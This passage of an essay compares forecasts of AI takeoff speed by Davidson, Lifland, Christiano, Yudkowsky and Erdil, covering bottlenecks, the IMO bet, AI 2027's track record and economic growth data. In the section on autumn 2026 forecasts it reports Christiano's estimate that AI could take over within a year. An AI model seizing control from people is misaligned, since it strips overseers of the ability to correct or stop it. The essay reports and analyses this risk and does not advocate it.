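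Greenblatt also imagines an AI company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think a tenth as fast as people, the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably progress far more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps a tenth as fast. It would be a strange coincidence if faster and better researchers helped that much up to exactly today's level and hardly at all beyond it. A defender of the bottleneck can reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more. Davidson considers Greenblatt's argument the strongest against the near-frontier version of the bottleneck, though not decisive.

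Some experiments also have to run in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last. Adding chips or researchers would not remove that delay. Davidson expects it to slow progress somewhat but doubts that it would keep the speed-up below tenfold.

Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by at least five OOMs in under a year, despite the bottleneck. A smaller explosion is more likely and could still cover most of a four-OOM gap.

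Even then, AI might lack the data to master other fields, as Tadepalli objected. When a commenter on Davidson's post raised the same objection, Davidson replied that AI systems could gather more experience of a field in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime, partly because every copy can learn from the others' experiments. This is more plausible in fields where computers can simulate the work than in fields where somebody has to build a laboratory first.

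## How the forecasts compare

Davidson gives about a 25% chance that takeoff will last less than a year, and Lifland gives 30%, but they define takeoff differently. Davidson measures it from AI that can do a fifth of paid cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, while Lifland measures it from AI that can take over a company's programming to superintelligence.

The table gives each view on its own definitions. "Not stated" means that the forecaster offers no figure.

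| View | Start and end | Effective compute gap | Expected duration | Chance of under a year | Years before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 4 OOMs (1 to 8) | 3 years | About 25% | AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output and speeds up research |
| Lifland of AI Futures Project, 2025 | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Not stated | About 2 years | 30% | AI speeds up coding first, then AI research |
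| Christiano | World output doubling in four years to doubling in one | Not stated | Four years or more if gradual | Not stated; at first about 30% that takeoff would fail his test, later 40–50% | Growth of about 19% a year |
| Yudkowsky | Start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence | Not stated, but near zero if chimpanzees are a good guide | Hours to a few years | Not stated | Ordinary growth |
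| Soares | AI with limited skills to AI whose skills carry over to almost anything | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Little warning |
| Erdil, 2026 | Start not stated; ends at full automation | Not stated | Not stated; median date 2040 | Not stated | Automation spreads through many industries |

Two entries are interpolations. Davidson gives a 20% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than three, which implies about 25% for less than one year. Lifland gives 30% for less than one year and 60% for less than three, which implies a median of about two years.

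### Why the durations are hard to compare

The choice of milestone can greatly change a forecast even when the forecaster's view of the future stays the same. Davidson gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year across the whole economy, but 10% in AI research, where takeoff starts earlier. Christiano measures output instead of ability, so if factories and power plants are slow to build, takeoff in the same world could last years longer by his measure than by Davidson's.

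The forecasts also depend on different assumptions. Davidson's forecast covers only futures in which AI can do all cognitive work by 2100. The AI Futures forecasters now assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to intervene could accept their model and still forecast a longer takeoff.

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive within a year is compatible with a gradual takeoff, because takeoff may have already started. If AI could do a fifth of AI research by the beginning of 2026, as Kwa assumed, and superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, takeoff in AI research would have lasted about two years.

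### Converting Davidson's forecast to Lifland's

We can roughly convert Davidson's forecast to Lifland's by adding up to a year to Davidson's takeoff. Davidson's takeoff ends when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional, while Lifland's ends at superintelligence, which Davidson expects less than a year later. He reasons that professional-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so at ten times the speed, the first doubling would take about five weeks.

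The start is harder to convert, because nobody knows what share of AI research tasks an Automated Coder could do. Davidson's median estimate is that AI will take five years to go from doing 20% of these tasks to doing 100%. If AI learns them at a steady rate, each additional 20 percentage points takes 15 months.

| Research tasks AI can do when it automates coding | Time until it can do all of them | Time until superintelligence |
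|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.75 years | 3.75 to 4.75 years |
| 60% | 2.5 years | 2.5 to 3.5 years |
| 80% | 1.25 years | 1.25 to 2.25 years |

Lifland's median of about two years fits the bottom row. It could also fit a lower share, because progress in Davidson's model speeds up towards the end, so the last tasks would take less time than the table implies. The two forecasts may therefore agree, even though one is three years and the other is two.

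The conversion is inexact because Davidson's five years include research on chips, which Lifland's model leaves out, and because adding the typical lengths of two successive stages doesn't give the true median of their combined length. It also can't be applied to Christiano's or Yudkowsky's forecasts, because their milestones don't correspond to any share of tasks.

### When a growth model looks like a threshold

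A growth model with a small enough gap gives much the same forecast as the threshold view. At the recent pace of fifteenfold growth in effective compute a year, AI crosses a gap of one order of magnitude in about ten months, even without helping with research. Davidson's definition allows companies a year to adopt AI for a task, so AI could go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it before many companies had finished adopting the earlier version. Economic statistics would show little sign of this beforehand, as Yudkowsky expects, even though AI's abilities had risen smoothly.

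If the gap is four orders of magnitude, the forecasts differ. In Davidson's model, AI worth trillions of dollars a year exists for years before full automation. Yudkowsky expects much less warning. He told Christiano that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or even an hour, because self-improvement could behave like a chain reaction, which changes sharply once its multiplier passes one.

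*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* objects that researchers can be useful without being fully competent. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the few problems they can't. AI that does two-thirds of the research should likewise be possible before AI that does all of it.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic defined this category itself, and outsiders can't easily check the figure. But if it is even roughly right, AI can do a sizeable part of AI research without being able to do all of it, which counts against the strongest form of the threshold view. The speed of the change is less reassuring for gradualists, because a rise this large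 in six months leaves little time to respond, whether or not it includes a jump.

Outside AI research, either view could still be right about whether AI will add $10 trillion a year to the world economy before it can do everything. AI doesn't yet add anything close to that amount.

### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event in the next few years on which their forecasts differed, and found only one: whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, giving his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. He estimated a 4% chance of an AI that could solve the hardest problem.

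Yudkowsky won. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that systems from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025. Both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, which Christiano's rules normally count as the hardest. Christiano confirmed the result for a prediction market on the question.

The result is weak evidence about which of them understands AI better. One forecaster gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and the other 8%, so the win should double the odds that the first one's view is right. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved the other way by only about 10%, because the two had given that outcome 84% and 92%. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and a commenter on the post believed that most people in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on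 AGI timelines* reports that Erdil also expected it to take about twice as long. The main lesson is that AI improved at mathematics faster than forecasters with very different views expected.

Christiano said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a loss would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and people's choices than on the steady scaling of machine learning. But he noted that few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about crowded fields, where he expects progress to be smooth. He added that the field had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate and little economic value.

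The way OpenAI won makes the case for a hard takeoff weaker than Christiano anticipated. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI used a general reasoning model without tools or internet access, and said that it had not built the model for the Olympiad. A win by a small team with a secret method for proving theorems would have fit Yudkowsky's picture better. OpenAI's win looks more like the effect of reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a broad improvement made many abilities grow faster.

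Yudkowsky also named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling over some four-year period before the world ends. That would be a far better test of takeoff, but nobody could settle a bet on it soon.

### AI 2027 so far

*AI 2027* made many checkable predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared those for 2025 with events and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions. By August, with more data, they estimated roughly 70–90%.

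At 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, AI would automate coding in mid-2027. These dates assume that progress stays at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace.

The authors judged that the scenario gave a good description of the automation of coding in early 2026. In the scenario, the best Chinese models were about six months behind the leading American company's, while one analysis estimated a gap of about four months. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario, and the public paid less attention to AI than predicted.

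After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. Reality was behind the scenario in the August comparison and ahead of it in the November one, partly because the two use different measures. The August figure combines many predictions, while the November figure covers only AI's effect on research, which matters most for takeoff but is much harder to measure.

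The comparison also depends on METR's central estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, Anthropic was progressing 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, and chips contributed their usual share of progress, software progress was roughly 1.5 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that the scenario has AI providing this much speedup in early 2026, so reality would be more than half a year behind the scenario.

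The grades cover only the years before takeoff. They show that the authors predicted the general course of events better than the timing, but they don't test the prediction that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

### Growth and productivity

Christiano's doubling test requires growth of about 19% a year for four years. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it would take more than 16 years to double. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, and at that rate it would take 33 years to double.

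So far, there is no sign of the four-year doubling. One good quarter in one country is poor evidence about the world economy. Axios also attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment, and building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run later makes anyone more productive.

This doesn't mean that the world has failed the test, since output hasn't doubled within a year either. Superintelligence in 2027 wouldn't settle the matter by itself. If robots and factories took time to build, output might grow by 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% over the next four years and double within a single year only after that. Output would nearly triple over those four years, so takeoff would count as gradual by Christiano's test even though AI had surpassed people before growth had risen much.

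If AI's economic value keeps growing at its recent pace, world output probably won't double over four years before it first doubles in one, as a gradual takeoff would require. AI Futures Project calculates that revenue growing 4.1-fold a year from $20 billion in late 2025 would reach $100 trillion, about the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. If all of this revenue were extra output, the first one-year doubling would start in mid-2031, when AI revenue would be about $48 trillion. Over the four years before that, AI would have raised world output by only about half, in addition to ordinary growth. Few industries have kept up such a pace for so long, and revenue is an imperfect measure of what AI adds to output.

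In 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 69% chance that takeoff would be gradual by Christiano's test, about four points lower than before his debate with Yudkowsky. Very powerful AI seemed much further away then, which left more time for a four-year doubling.

### Forecasts in autumn 2026

Forecasters who disagree about takeoff have all moved towards earlier dates:

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
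|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2022: 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026: 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Patel | Early 2026: superintelligence at least most of a decade away | AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
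| Erdil | 2025: full automation in 2045 or later | Median of 2040 for full automation |

Christiano's forecast is the most striking, because he has long been the best-known gradualist. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk that AI takes over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. His main worry is the feedback loop he has always expected, in which AI does more and more AI research and so rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of research labour. Mowshowitz remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). Christiano has therefore changed his mind more about how soon takeoff will end than about how it works.

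Patel's change of mind came largely from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it won Olympiad gold, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want training methods that work, while mathematicians want to understand their subject. A researcher told Patel that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many of the ideas behind it were already known. A tireless AI that connects known ideas might find many such improvements.

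The comparison is weaker where experiments need a lot of compute. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but a company may need thousands of chips to test whether a new training method works at full scale. METR's evidence from Anthropic, which Patel also cites, comes mostly from well-defined tasks. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. That would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert doesn't think the resulting models would be dramatically different in nature.

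Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has become much more open to the possibility of an intelligence explosion. In 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* described Erdil and Besiroglu as thinking one implausible, though they expected the economy eventually to double every year or two. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years, AI will improve itself so quickly on a fixed supply of chips that it makes about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

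Kokotajlo and Erdil both think that even the lower probability is high enough to require serious plans. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving for many orders of magnitude without more chips or new real-world data. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI needing far more data than people do to disappear soon after AI automates AI research. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long run of improvement.

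Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts for 2027 differ enough that they can be tested before long. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
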